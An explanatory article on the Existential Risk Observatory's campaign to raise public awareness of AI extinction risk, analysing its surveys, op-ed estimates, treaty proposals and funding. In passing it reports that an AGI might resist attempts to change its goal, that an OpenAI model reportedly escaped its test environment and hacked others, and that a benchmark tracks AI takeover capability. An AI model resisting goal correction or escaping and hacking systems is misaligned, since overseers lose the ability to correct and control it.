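# The Existential Risk Observatory's Case for Public Awareness of Existential Risk, and the Case for Caution in Effective Altruism

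## The Observatory and its argument for telling the public

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Some existential risks are natural, such as an asteroid strike or a supervolcano, and others are caused by people. The *Existential risk* entry on the EA Forum, the online discussion board of the effective altruism (EA) movement, lists accidents in synthetic biology and unaligned artificial intelligence (AI whose goals do not match those of people) as human-caused risks. Many people who work on existential risks belong to EA, which uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good.

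People in and around the movement have disagreed about whether to tell the general public about existential risk. The Existential Risk Observatory, a small nonprofit in Amsterdam, exists to do so. Its founder, Otto Barten, holds that telling the public does more good than harm. Others have worried that publicity could cause a backlash that leaves the cause worse off than silence would have, or turn the topic into a partisan issue. Another worry is information hazards, which are risks of harm from spreading true information, such as an accurate recipe for a more contagious virus.

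Barten studied physics and sustainable energy technology, and worked as an energy engineer, data scientist and entrepreneur, according to London Futurists, a podcast that interviewed him in 2025. He left his work on the energy transition to start the Observatory in May 2021. That August he presented it on the EA Forum, where he posts as Otto, in *Introducing the Existential Risk Observatory* (Otto, 2021). The Observatory then had a board of three, a team of four and no outside funding. He preferred newspapers to social media because a newspaper leaves room for a careful message and makes it more credible, while a post may have to be sensational to get noticed. Besides publishing op-eds, the Observatory held conferences and debates, and from December 2022 it also ran surveys.

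### The argument in four premises

Barten made his case in prose, but it rests on four premises:

1. Most people do not know about existential risk.
2. If more people knew, more talent, funding, institutes, priority and diversity would go into reducing it and, as Barten added later, governments would regulate.
3. A small organisation can raise awareness cheaply.
4. Responsible communication does little harm.

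Barten gave no figures for public ignorance in 2021, but the Observatory has since measured it in surveys. It counts people as aware if they name AI, unprompted, among the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years. Most people are still unaware by that measure, though the share who are aware has grown. Barten put it at 24 percent of the US public in December 2025. The measure is strict. Someone who has read a book on the dangers of AI, but thinks nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change are more likely to cause extinction, counts as unaware. A low score therefore shows that few people put AI near the top of the list, though more may have heard of the problem.

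The benefits in the second premise require reaching very different numbers of people. Talent and money can come from a handful of readers. In early 2023, Barten and Yampolskiy (2023) estimated in *Why Uncontrollable AI Looks More Likely Than Ever* that roughly 100 researchers were working on the misalignment of advanced AI, so a few dozen recruits would have been a large gain, and finding them did not require persuading a whole country. Diversity, by which Barten meant a wider range of people in the field and so a more robust response, can also start small. Regulation, however, needs voters who care enough to move politicians, or politicians who care without that pressure. The argument had moved far from its first form when Otto Barten asked, in comments on the EA Forum, how to inform "sufficiently large portions of society" to get robust rules.

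By November 2024, Barten was blaming low awareness for political defeats. In an appeal for funds, he cited SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, and asked, "Why solve a problem one does not see in the first place?" The example is awkward for him because the state's legislature passed the bill when, by the Observatory's own figures, about 15 percent of Americans were aware of the risk. The governor then vetoed it. The premise holds only if awareness turns into a demand that politicians notice, and the best evidence on that comes from opinion polls and the fate of actual laws.

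Barten's appeal supports the claim that outreach is cheap with a list of prices: about $35,000 for two articles in leading media and ten supporting ones, $20,000 for an event, and $18,000 for a policy paper. He also gave a "conversion rate", the share of readers who newly connect AI with human extinction after seeing an item. Surveys of about 50 people per item put it between 34 and 50 percent, and he assumed that about half of the effect would last. These figures don't give a cost per person, which also depends on how many people read the articles. Still, the Existential Risk Observatory urged funders in a LinkedIn post to judge outreach projects by how many people they convince per dollar, and called public awareness "the only benchmark that matters". That is a sensible way to compare two awareness campaigns, but it assumes that the argument's second premise is right about what awareness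 achieves.

Barten's 2021 post listed panic, depression, passiveness, politicisation and the crowding out of other important topics as side effects that people might fear. He replied that books and articles on existential risk had already reached a general audience, through *The Guardian*, *The Economist*, *The New Yorker* and other outlets, and that the Observatory had not found these effects to any significant extent in the responses on social media. The Observatory also took precautions against information hazards, such as leaving out technical details. The social media responses support the premise only if the harms would show up in reactions to an article, and if many articles would do no more damage than a few. Panic might well show up in such reactions, but politicisation takes years and appears in how parties and voters align, so events since 2023 are a better test of it than anything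 Barten could have looked at in 2021.

### Two op-eds in 2021

The Observatory wanted the number of articles in major Dutch news outlets that mentioned existential risk in a relevant context to rise by at least 25 percent by the end of March 2022. In January 2022 it announced that it had met this target. Dutch national print media had run seven articles on existential risk and AI in 2021 without the Observatory's help, and the Observatory had added two, an increase of 29 percent. One appeared in *De Telegraaf*, the country's largest newspaper, and the other in the Amsterdam paper *Het Parool*. Because the base was so small, each op-ed added 14 percentage points, and two were enough to meet the target.

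The Observatory found academics to work with, hired a freelance press officer with experience in journalism, wrote to reporters who had shown an interest, and submitted the articles until an outlet accepted them. It then estimated how many people the articles had influenced, using the following figures.

| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Op-eds added | 2 | The Observatory's own count |
| Combined readership of the two papers | 1.2 million, of which 540,000 in print | Claimed readership |
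| Readers who change their opinion | 15–20% | Earlier research on op-eds |
| Changes that last | About half | Earlier research on op-eds |
| Lasting changes of opinion | 90,000–120,000 people | Multiplication |

The Observatory had measured only the first of the inputs. The readership figure covers people who read the newspapers, and nobody reads everything in a newspaper. If one reader in ten read the op-ed, the result falls to between 9,000 and 12,000 people. If only print readers are counted and all of them read it, the result is 40,500 to 54,000.

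The two percentages probably come from *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018), whose results they match. Morton (2018), in *Weird Science*, reports that the researchers enrolled 3,567 people online and randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of five op-eds. Coppock and his co-authors found that the op-eds shifted readers' views on the policy in question by the equivalent of 10 to 20 percentage points, and that the shifts lasted at least a month. A Yale University release, *Study shows newspaper op-eds change minds* (2018), adds that the gap between readers and the control group closed by about half in the first ten days, then changed little up to day 30. The researchers put the cost at between 50 cents and $3 per mind changed.

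Borrowing the experiment's figures is reasonable as a first guess, but the Dutch case differs in two ways. Participants in the experiment were asked to read the op-ed, whereas a subscriber to *De Telegraaf* can skip it. The op-eds also argued for libertarian policies such as a flat tax, as Yale Alumni Magazine reports, and agreeing with a tax proposal is different from coming to see AI as a threat to the species. This second difference could make the borrowed figures too high or too low. People who have never thought about a danger may be easier to persuade than people with settled views on tax, and the Observatory's later conversion rates were higher than the figures it borrowed. The 2021 calculation is an estimate rather than a count of people convinced, but it gives a reason to try, since even 9,000 lasting changes of mind would be a good result for two articles.

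Barten soon came to think that informing the leaders of the public debate, "who then inform others", mattered more than the number of readers. In an update after further op-eds, he reported that leading journalists, one of them a columnist, had begun to take an interest, and that most of the informing happened in person. If he is right, an op-ed with a few thousand readers can matter a good deal when the right columnist is among them, and a survey of ordinary readers will miss much of its effect.

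### From awareness to a treaty

By 2023 Barten could point to about ten articles in leading Dutch newspapers, a sold-out debate and a motion that the Dutch parliament had passed. He also reached the American press through TIME, whose *Otto Barten* page lists four articles between February 2023 and November 2024. The demands in them grew quickly.

The first, written with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, mostly described the problem. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, could also do AI research and so improve itself. Once it had a goal, the two authors argued, people would have no known way to change that goal, and the system could be expected to resist attempts to do so. They asked only for more safety researchers, serious study of regulation, and AI developers who keep the public informed.

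Five months later Barten and Joep Meindertsma called on governments to ban the training of any model likely to be more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Meindertsma had founded PauseAI, a movement that campaigns for a halt to AI development. Regulators would judge a model's likely capability by the amount of computation used to train it, corrected for more efficient algorithms. The United States and Britain could begin alone, and an international agreement would follow. Barten and Meindertsma answered the charge that this was unrealistic by saying that society had barely begun to take in the danger and that support could grow fast once it did, so their political case depends entirely on the second premise.

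Alongside the articles, the Observatory held public talks ahead of the AI safety summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and in Korea in 2024, and planned another for Paris. AI researchers such as Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio met journalists and members of parliament at its debates. This audience fits the idea of informing people who inform others.

In TIME in November 2024, Barten proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, a less drastic measure than a pause. Its signatories, including the United States and China, would agree to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. AI Safety Institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models, would decide when that point had come. Existing systems and single-purpose AI would still be allowed, as would more general systems if the developer showed a regulator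 that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002 percent a year. Barten argued that many people find an immediate pause politically unpalatable while AGI may still be far off, but that a breakthrough could bring it within months, so the rules have to exist beforehand. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, a South China Morning Post op-ed of May 2025, adds that each country fears giving the other an advantage by regulating alone, and that treaties are the classic remedy.

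Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, turned the idea into provisions. The treaty would work in steps:

- The institutes set a threshold of training computation, and revise it as needed. Other proposals had put theirs anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 arithmetic operations; this one leaves the number open.
- Above the threshold, public evaluators with access to a model's inner workings test it at intervals during development. If they find the risk unacceptable, the state must see that development pauses.
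- Accredited private auditors check the developer's security and risk management.
- Cloud companies identify their customers and report how much computation they use, while governments trace chips through customs data, remote sensing and inspections.

The test is the weak point, because the decision to halt rests with bodies whose tools cannot yet settle it. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK institute's own view that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. Barten acknowledged in 2024 that the question would remain difficult, but argued that someone has to decide and that public institutes are better placed to do so than the companies.

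Scholefield and colleagues also concede that a treaty may require a shift in how the public and policymakers perceive risk, and that people may respond only to evidence of concrete harm. They want companies to report incidents and citizens to be able to report them, partly because this could raise awareness. In 2021 the Observatory had hoped that a well-made argument in a newspaper would raise awareness before anything went wrong.

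The Observatory's recent work is almost all about AI. In January 2026 it and PauseAI released TakeOverBench, a website that tracks how far AI is from being able to take over. Barten also lists a project with the research group MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The project is meant to help researchers agree on how exactly AI might threaten human existence. The Observatory has also continued its awareness surveys.

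### Who paid for it

The first outside grant to the Observatory in its funder's records came from the same circles in which others were urging caution. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) lists $44,000 in general support from the investor Jaan Tallinn, in a round whose largest grant was $1,274,000. Barten took the grant as proof that his approach "has backing in the existential risk community". The fund, however, says that its process favours projects that at least one adviser is excited about, and that its grants do not represent the advisers' average opinion. Still, the fund marks grants that an adviser wished to disown publicly, and it did not mark the Observatory's.

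The Long-Term Future Fund, part of the movement's own EA Funds, followed in December 2023. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations*, record a grant of $24,484 for events with experts, politicians and journalists, meant to inform and influence policymaking. That is roughly the price of one event on Barten's list, and it paid for meetings with influential people rather than for mass outreach. But the same fund also paid for publicity, despite the fears of some members of the movement. It gave $121,575 to Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, and $59,223 to an anonymous grantee for a channel aimed at the general public.

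In November 2024 Barten described the earlier grants as relatively modest and said that the Observatory had money for about five months. One of those funders, the Long-Term Future Fund, has since closed, and a new Transformative AI Fund has replaced it, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*.

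## What the media experiments found

Barten's conversion rates come from surveys that the Observatory began in December 2022. These surveys are his main evidence that a small organisation can change what people think about AI. In each one, people answered questions about human extinction, read an article or watched a video about the danger from AI, and answered the same questions again.

### Ten surveys of fifty people

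Alexia Georgiadis wrote the first study for the Observatory, which Barten, posting as Otto, summarised on the EA Forum in *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023). Georgiadis recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, an online platform for paid survey participants, and ran ten surveys of 50 people each. Everyone in a survey saw the same item, and Georgiadis compared their responses from before and after seeing it, a method called a pre-post design. Three items were videos, featuring Elon Musk, the YouTuber PewDiePie and (on CNN) Stephen Hawking. The other seven were articles from CNBC, Salon, Vox, *The Washington Post* and the Dutch newspapers *AD* and *Trouw*.

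Georgiadis measured the change with two indicators. For the Human Extinction Events indicator, participants answered the Observatory's awareness question, listing three causes of extinction in order of probability. She counted people as more aware if, after seeing the item, they added AI to their list or ranked AI higher. People who had already put AI first could not rank it higher, so she counted them as unaffected. For the Human Extinction Percentage, participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction within 100 years. She counted any increase as an effect and a decrease as no effect.

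By the Events indicator, an average of 40 percent of participants became more aware, ranging from 26 percent for the weakest item to 64 percent for the strongest. Only about 7 percent had named AI beforehand, so people who newly named it must account for at least 33 of the 40 percentage points. The Observatory said in a discussion of *Paper Summary* on the website LessWrong that people typically listed climate change, an asteroid strike or a pandemic instead of AI.

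Participants' mean estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. The starting figure is surprisingly high, given that hardly anyone had thought to list AI before a question mentioned it. People seem to have no settled number in mind, so the level of these estimates means little, and even the change in them should be interpreted cautiously.

Videos were more effective than articles by an average of 4.8 points, and the effects were larger among women and people with a bachelor's degree. But there were only three videos, all in English and featuring famous people, while three of the seven articles were in Dutch. The format may have mattered less than the content. Geoffrey Miller, a commenter on the EA Forum, credited the CNN clip's success to Hawking's reputation. Jakub Kraus replied that most of the clip was an interview with the author James Barrat,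 and that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had not done especially well. With only one item of each kind, it is impossible to tell who was right.

### The follow-up and the question of a pause

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with seven new items and only American participants. This time it also asked how concerned participants were, on a scale from 0 to 10, and whether they trusted the outlet.

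| Item | Trusted the outlet | Became more aware | Rise in mean extinction estimate (points) | Rise in mean concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* | Over 80% | 52% | About 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN | Over 80% | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC | Over 80% | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| TIME (Eliezer Yudkowsky) | Over 80% | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| TIME (Barten and Yampolskiy) | Over 80% | Between 30% and 48% | About 4 | 1.3 |
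| Fox News article | 55% | About 30% | About 4 | 0.9 |
| Fox News video | 62% | About 30% | About 8 | 0.7 |

The Observatory's first post on the follow-up gives a total of 350 participants, which matches seven surveys of 50 people each. Its second post gives 300 but lists the same seven items, so 300 is probably an error.

One of the tested articles was the TIME piece that Barten had written with Yampolskiy, so the Observatory was evaluating its own director's work. It reported that the article tied for the smallest rise in the extinction estimate, much less than the rise from Yudkowsky's article in the same magazine demanding that AI development be shut down. Barten may also have written the Salon article in the first study, since Salon has an author page for him, and the two *Trouw* articles may be op-eds that the Observatory placed in that large Dutch newspaper in 2022.

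The Observatory concluded that trusted outlets persuade more people. That is plausible, but the outlets carried different messages. The Fox News video was about the White House's response to concerns over AI, while *The Economist* explained how to stop AI from "going rogue". A fair test would show the same text under different outlets' names. Fox News also moved the mean extinction estimate about as much as *The Economist* did, but it barely moved the median. The Observatory took this as a sign that a few people who trust Fox had changed their answers a lot.

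The questions about a pause come closest to what Barten wants from public awareness. According to the second post by the Existential Risk Observatory, 24 percent of participants at first answered "Yes" when asked whether AI labs should stop training systems more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months, and 39 percent did afterwards. Support for a government-imposed pause, if the labs were slow to act, rose from 22 to 35 percent. The Observatory also reported that a majority in every survey thought development should stop or that a pause was at least worth considering, but this majority includes everyone who answered "Maybe". Counted the same way, an average of 61 percent were already in favour before they read anything.

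A rise of 15 points among 350 people is too large to be luck, but its cause is less clear. The highest "Yes" shares, 54 percent, followed the CNN and CNBC items, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the New York University professor Gary Marcus argued for exactly this pause. Participants heard a case for a policy and then agreed with it more often. Barten's second premise is that people who learn of the danger will demand regulation. An item that describes the danger without recommending a policy would test that premise better.

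### From changed answers to effective outreach

Suppose that the answers changed as much as the Observatory reports. Several things still stand between that result and the conclusion that outreach works.

The Observatory had no control group of people who answered the same questions twice but read about something other than AI in between. Such a group would have shown how much answers change when people aren't told anything about AI. This gap is not very serious for the Events indicator, because it's hard to believe that a third of participants would have newly named AI after reading an unrelated article.

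A bigger problem is that participants could guess the purpose. Someone who lists three causes of extinction, watches a video about AI wiping out humanity and then gets the same question again knows which answer the researcher hopes for. Even participants who do not want to please the researcher may name AI because they have just heard about it. A control group that read an unrelated article would not remove either effect. It would be better to ask both groups again weeks later, ideally in a survey that seems unrelated to the first. The Observatory collected its answers immediately, so its surveys did not measure how much of the effect lasts.

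As in the op-ed experiment by Coppock and his co-authors, participants had to read or watch the item, so the 40 percent does not cover people who would skip it. Those who choose to read an article on AI and extinction may also be worried about it already. The Observatory showed Fox News items to people who had not chosen them and who often distrusted the channel, so the result is weak evidence of how Fox's own audience would react.

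Peter Wildeford, another commenter on the EA Forum, warned that people on Prolific are "quite liberal and quite educated", that 74 percent of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump, and that the Observatory had not reweighted its sample to match the population. He also asked whether 300 people were enough. The Observatory replied that this depends on the size of the effect, because a small sample can show a change from 5 to 50 percent but not a difference of 1 percent. It added that larger studies by others would be valuable.

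That answers the question about numbers well but not the one about weighting, because a large effect in an unusual group can still be peculiar to that group. In Georgiadis's own results, people with a bachelor's degree responded more strongly, so a sample with too many of them will make an item look more persuasive than it is. On the other hand, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 British adults on Prolific much the same open question in 2024 and weighted their answers by age, ethnicity, gender, region, education and vote. It estimated that 9 percent of the British public would name AI, close to the Observatory's unweighted 7 percent for Americans and 11 percent for the Dutch. Prolific may therefore not distort people's starting point very much, but nobody has checked whether it distorts their reaction to an article.

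The reply about large effects also fails for comparisons between items. The 95 percent margin of error for a share *p* of *n* people is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 40 percent of 50 people, that gives

1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 50) ≈ 0.14,

or about 14 points either way, so the true share could be anything from 26 to 54 percent. For the gap of 22 points between *The Economist* and Fox News, the uncertainty in both surveys counts:

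1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48 / 50 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 50) ≈ 0.19.

The gap could be as small as 3 points or as large as 41. It is also the widest gap among seven items, so it is probably wide partly by chance. Chance probably also widened the first study's range of 26 to 64 percent. If all ten items had worked equally well, chance would typically have spread the results over about 20 points. The actual spread was 38, so some items probably worked better than others, but a ranking of them would be unreliable. The average over all 500 participants is much more precise, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

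Vasco Grilo objected to the scoring of the Human Extinction Percentage. He argued that counting a fall as "no effect" makes an item that reassures some readers look better than it should, and that counting every rise the same makes a change of one point look as important as a change of fifty. He suggested reporting the mean change instead. Barten replied that the paper did give mean changes, by country and by survey, and that the methodology section should have made this clear. His reply is valid for the rise from 13.5 to 20.3 percent, because a mean takes the falls into account. The Events indicator also largely avoids the problem, because at most 7 percent of participants had named AI in the first place and could have dropped it from their list or moved it down.

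### Experiments with a comparison

Grilo's worry applies more strongly when people give probabilities, as polls by the research group AI Impacts show. For *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Katja Grace and Nathan Young polled about 570 Americans over four rounds. Each participant estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or leave humanity largely powerless, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated it again. In the main round, 20 percent of people raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and the rest gave the same answer, so the average estimate rose by about 1.3 points. A researcher who counted only the rises would have reported that the arguments worked on one person in five.

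One of the eleven arguments was a sham, which claimed only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, but it did little to raise their estimates of the risk. Two of the serious arguments did even less. The appeal to expert opinion did worst, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to persuade the public by quoting eminent scientists. One reader of the results suggested that people who had started with higher estimates may have moved down towards the 5 percent that the argument gave as an example of what experts believe.

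When AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument in an early round, 21 people lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them. The sample was tiny, and Grace calls the whole project "small and scrappy", but the result is relevant because newspaper readers will also hear from people who think the danger is nonsense. The Observatory's surveys do not account for their influence.

Better experiments do find that warnings have an effect. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They assigned some participants to read five headlines with short lead texts about AI as a threat to humanity, while a control group read none. On a scale from 1 to 5, the headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28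 points in one study and 0.25 in another, or 6 to 7 percent of the scale's length. When the researchers used a scale from 1 to 10, the effect was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for testing many hypotheses at once. Reading five full articles might change people's ratings more than reading five headlines.

The closest match to the Observatory's work is Johanna's Oxford master's dissertation, which the EA Forum post *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* summarises. Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles on AI risk, with a fearful, a hopeful or a mixed tone. The fearful article raised the share who rated the existential risk "extremely high" from 2 to 9 percent and cut the share who rated it "extremely low" to a third of the control group's. It also increased support for a six-month pause the most. All three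 articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Because the experiment had a control group, its evidence that a single article can shift opinion on policy makes the Observatory's results on a pause easier to believe. Johanna asked readers to treat the findings with caution because the study tested many things without firm hypotheses. Barten, who liked the study, commented that with one article per tone, some other difference between the articles could explain their different effects, a flaw shared by his own comparison of *The Economist* with Fox News.

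Giving people more detail about a danger does not always make them more worried. *Study Report*, by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking (October 2025), describes an experiment in which 403 Americans read one-sentence definitions of 16 concerns about AI, from deepfakes to superintelligence. A random half also read a longer description of each, with examples. Their average concern was 0.14 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups read about every danger, so the experiment measured the effect of added detail rather than of hearing about a danger for the first time. In addition, 74 percent of participants said they already had at least moderate knowledge of AI. If awareness campaigns work mainly by telling people about a danger they had not considered, a short mention may achieve nearly as much as a careful article, but the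 effect will shrink as more people hear of the danger.

### An evening at Harvard

There has been less research on in-person events, which the Observatory also runs. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the anonymous answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event.

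Participants' mean estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but participants chose between ranges, and this was an increase of only one range. Kestin and Soares reported that 33 percent of people raised their estimate and 7 percent lowered it. The share who agreed that the risk should be a global priority started at 93 percent, so it had little room to grow, but strong agreement rose from 73 to 85 percent.

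Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the topic raised their estimate, and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. The groups had started from similar estimates, so the difference arose during the evening. This fits Barten's view that people change their minds when they first hear the argument, although the share of newcomers who raised their estimate has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points.

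The study has most of the weaknesses of the Observatory's surveys. It had no control group, attendees answered right after the talk, and, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge, they may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker who had just warned of extinction. That speaker was one of the two researchers. The audience was also unlike the general public. Attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and only one of the 89 had never heard the argument before. An event like this can strengthen the views of interested people and persuade some who know a little, but the people the Observatory most wants to inform did not attend.

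Other researchers doubt that extinction is the best place to start. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built around existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern rises when messages address harms closer to home, such as job losses. In the summer of 2026, the consultancy Engagious tested messages on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the story that worked with all the groups began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then turned to catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to measure how many people a message would persuade. Still, nearly all the articles and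 videos the Observatory has compared lead with the gravest danger, and it has not yet tested whether they work better than a warning that builds up to it.

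## Whether awareness is rising and whether it leads to action

Participants in the media experiments changed their answers within minutes of reading an article. The Observatory has put its awareness question to new groups of Americans on Prolific since December 2022 to see whether the wider public is changing its mind too. The question asks for "three events, in order of probability" that could cause human extinction. The answers "robots" and "computers" count as AI, but "technology" does not. The Observatory reports that 34 percent of respondents named AI in the latest survey, almost five times the share in the first.

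| Survey | Named AI | Change (points) | 95% margin of error for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | – | – |
| April 2023 | 12% | +5 | ±4 |
| April 2024 | 15% | +3 | ±5 |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 | ±6 |
| By August 2026 | 34% | +10 | ±7 |

The margins assume 300 participants per survey, except for about 350 Americans in each of the first two, whose figures are the "before" answers from the media experiments. For the change from 12 to 15 percent, the margin is

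1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 350 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 300) ≈ 0.05,

so the true change could be anything from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 8. Chance is unlikely to explain the other three rises, including the two most recent. The earliest is smaller than the Observatory made it sound, though. The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* gives the increase from 6.9 to 12.3 percent as 178 percent, when it is 78 percent.

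Barten suspects that awareness also rose faster in 2026 than in the two years before, though he calls this speculative. Awareness grew by about 1.25 points a month between the last two surveys and by 0.45 points a month in the 20 months before that. He is right to be careful, because the difference of about 0.8 points a month is smaller than its margin of error of about 1.1 points.

Barten says that some participants do not take every question seriously and that some contradict themselves, so he does not consider the 34 percent very meaningful by itself. Careless answers distort the trend little if they are equally common in every survey, but they distort it more if their nature changes. By 2026 some participants may have been letting a chatbot answer for them, and a chatbot asked for likely causes of extinction will often name AI. The mix of people on Prolific may also have changed, and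 the Observatory does not correct for that. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a more reliable method, surveying about 1,300 Americans in early 2026 and again that summer from a probability-based panel, whose members are selected at random from the public rather than volunteers. If such a survey included the Observatory's question, the trend would be much harder to dispute.

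### What it means to name AI

When the Existential Risk Observatory published its December 2025 result on LessWrong, a reader objected that someone who thinks extinction is nearly impossible and someone who expects it within decades can list the same top three risks. Barten agreed but doubted that this mattered much, because most people find human extinction almost absurd and very few have three other serious worries about it. He added that asking for probabilities works worse, since many people give a number, sometimes a high one, without seeing any extinction risk from AI. Trends in the lists and the probabilities were usually similar.

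British data cast doubt on part of this reply. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) analysed the Rethink Priorities survey of 1,452 adults. About 90 percent named three different kinds of cause, though they may not have worried much about any of them. Climate change appeared on 58 percent of lists, nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction on 42 percent, pandemics on 37 percent and cosmic events such as asteroids on 25 percent. Because each list had only three places, AI can also gain mentions when another worry fades. Elsey and Moss suggest this as one explanation for a surprising result, that voters for the right-wing party Reform UK tended to be the most likely to name AI. These voters were much less likely to name climate change, which left room for another cause. The same could happen over time if people who would have written "pandemic" in 2022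 no longer think of it. That might account for a few points of the American rise, but hardly most of it.

Barten thought the British estimate of 9 percent was close enough to his own earlier figures to give confidence in both studies. But PauseAI's *Polls and surveys* lists a later Observatory result of 19 percent for the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, apparently from about the time the Observatory found 15 percent in the United States. Sampling error in a survey of 300 people would explain only 4 or 5 points of the gap, and the rest probably comes from weighting or from how each group classified vague answers. The Observatory's figure for any single year could therefore be far too high, but its trend is more reliable because the Observatory asks the same question in the same way each time.

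Pollsters get different numbers when they show people a list of dangers. In Britain, YouGov (2023) let people choose up to three likely causes of extinction from a list. The share choosing robots or AI was 5 percent in 2016, 7 percent in February 2022 and 17 percent in 2023, and no other cause rose between the last two surveys. The figure can still be low when people may choose only one cause from a list. Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults in April 2023 for the single most likely cause, and 4 percent picked AI.

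Both British surveys allowed three answers, so they are easier to compare. More people named climate change when they had to think of causes themselves (58 percent) than chose it from the list in YouGov's poll (38 percent), probably because most of them named three things, while YouGov's participants seem to have ticked two on average. Fewer people named AI (9 percent) than chose it from the list (17 percent). Elsey and Moss offer two explanations. People may not think of AI on their own but find it plausible when they see it on a list, or they may think of it but not mention it for fear of looking silly. If the second explanation is right, awareness in Barten's sense could rise in the American series simply because the idea had become respectable, without anyone learning anything new.

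### What raised awareness

It is fairly clear that more Americans now think of AI when asked about extinction. It is harder to show that media coverage caused the change, and harder still to attribute it to the Observatory.

The case for media coverage rests on timing. The Observatory linked the first rise to the publicity around ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022. In each of the Observatory's April 2023 surveys, at least 80 percent of participants knew of ChatGPT. Barten attributes the latest rise to faster progress in AI, what he calls the "rogue AI summer" of 2026, and the press attention that summer received. One of the summer's incidents was the OpenAI model's escape that Engagious described to its focus groups.

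The year from April 2023 to April 2024 fits this explanation less well. Hundreds of experts signed a statement comparing the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and Britain hosted the Bletchley Park summit, yet awareness hardly changed. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout. Perhaps people respond more to a new product or an alarming incident than to a warning. If so, an organisation that publishes warnings will have trouble raising awareness in a year without either, though it may help people interpret an incident when one occurs.

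The rise in awareness is too large for the Observatory to be its main cause. The United States has about 265 million adults, so the rise from 7 to 24 percent by December 2025 would correspond to about 45 million people. Barten estimates that the Observatory had convinced 1.8 million people across all countries by about that time. Even if they had all been Americans, they would account for 4 percent of the rise, or less than one percentage point of awareness. The surveys are far too small to detect such a contribution. In Britain, the figure in YouGov's poll more than doubled while the Observatory was still publishing mainly in Dutch newspapers.

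### The 1.8 million

Barten arrived at 1.8 million by multiplying the estimated audience of the Observatory's articles by an average "persistent conversion rate" of 22 percent, which implies an audience of about 8 million. He based the audience estimate mostly on circulation figures and acknowledges that it may be too high. As with the Dutch op-eds of 2021, if one in ten of a publication's readers read the article, the total falls to 180,000.

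The rate is also uncertain because the Observatory's media studies did not measure how much of the effect lasts. Otto assumed that about half does, citing "previous research" that he did not name. Coppock and his co-authors found about the same share for op-eds, but they asked readers for their opinion on an issue. The Observatory's participants instead have to think of AI unprompted, which may be easy just after reading an article about AI and much harder a month later.

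The national series allows a rough check on the 1.8 million estimate. If an article lastingly converted 22 percent of ordinary readers, and half of all Americans read it, awareness would rise by about 11 points. Awareness rose by at most 8 points between April 2023 and April 2024, when many articles about AI risk were published. Either far fewer than half of Americans read such an article, or articles convert a smaller share of readers in ordinary life than in a survey. Both explanations are plausible, and either would make the estimate too high.

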